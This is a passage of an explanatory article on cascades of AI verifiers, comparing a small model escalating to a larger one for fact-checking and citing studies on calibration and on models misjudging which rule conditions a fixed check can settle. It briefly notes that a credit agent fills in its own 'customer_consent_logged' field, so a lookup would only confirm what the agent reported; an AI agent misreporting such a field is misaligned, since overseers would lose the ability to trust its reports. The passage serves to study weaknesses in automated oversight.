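| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The cascade matched Astra's accuracy for a third of the price but accepted more unsupported claims. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well, so Jev's probability was of little use for deciding which claims to pass on, at least in a sample this small. According to Do Rosario and Atef, telling supported claims from unsupported ones is a different ability from telling one's own correct verdicts from one's mistakes. A cascade needs the second ability, and Jev was worse at it.

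Cascades can work when the small model's confidence helps predict whether its answer is correct. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models graded educational assessments and passed uncertain cases to larger ones, which cut costs by 49% to 81%. The Gemini cascade saved the most but agreed less with human graders than the large model alone did, because the small model's confidence was poorly calibrated.

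Asking a model what it can settle may not help. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gave four models conditions taken from rules and asked whether a fixed check could settle each one. For example, a few lines of code can check that a company keeps logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but on the rules of a working credit agent they wrongly called 29% to 71% of the judgement cases checkable, and a cascade would never escalate those cases.

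GPT-4o had the highest rate on the agent's rules, 71%, but only 1% on regulatory text, so a model's caution in one area may not carry over to another. One agent rule forbids setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A simple lookup would only confirm what the agent reported, because the agent itself fills in the field.

The evidence from the credit agent is narrow. It covers 73 conditions, 24 of which required judgement, and 20 of those came from rules that combine a fixed check with a judgement. Deciding whether a rule needs judgement also differs from deciding whether a fact needs a search. Still, the same overconfidence appeared in factual checking, where GPT-4o gave verdicts on most of the 2025 claims in *RealFactBench* but did no better than guessing.

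A developer can decide when to search based partly on signals other than the model's confidence, for instance by always searching for evidence on claims about events after the training cutoff or about people with few Wikipedia page views. It also makes sense to search for evidence on a random sample of the claims the first verifier was confident about. If search overturns many of those verdicts, the cascade is skipping too many searches.
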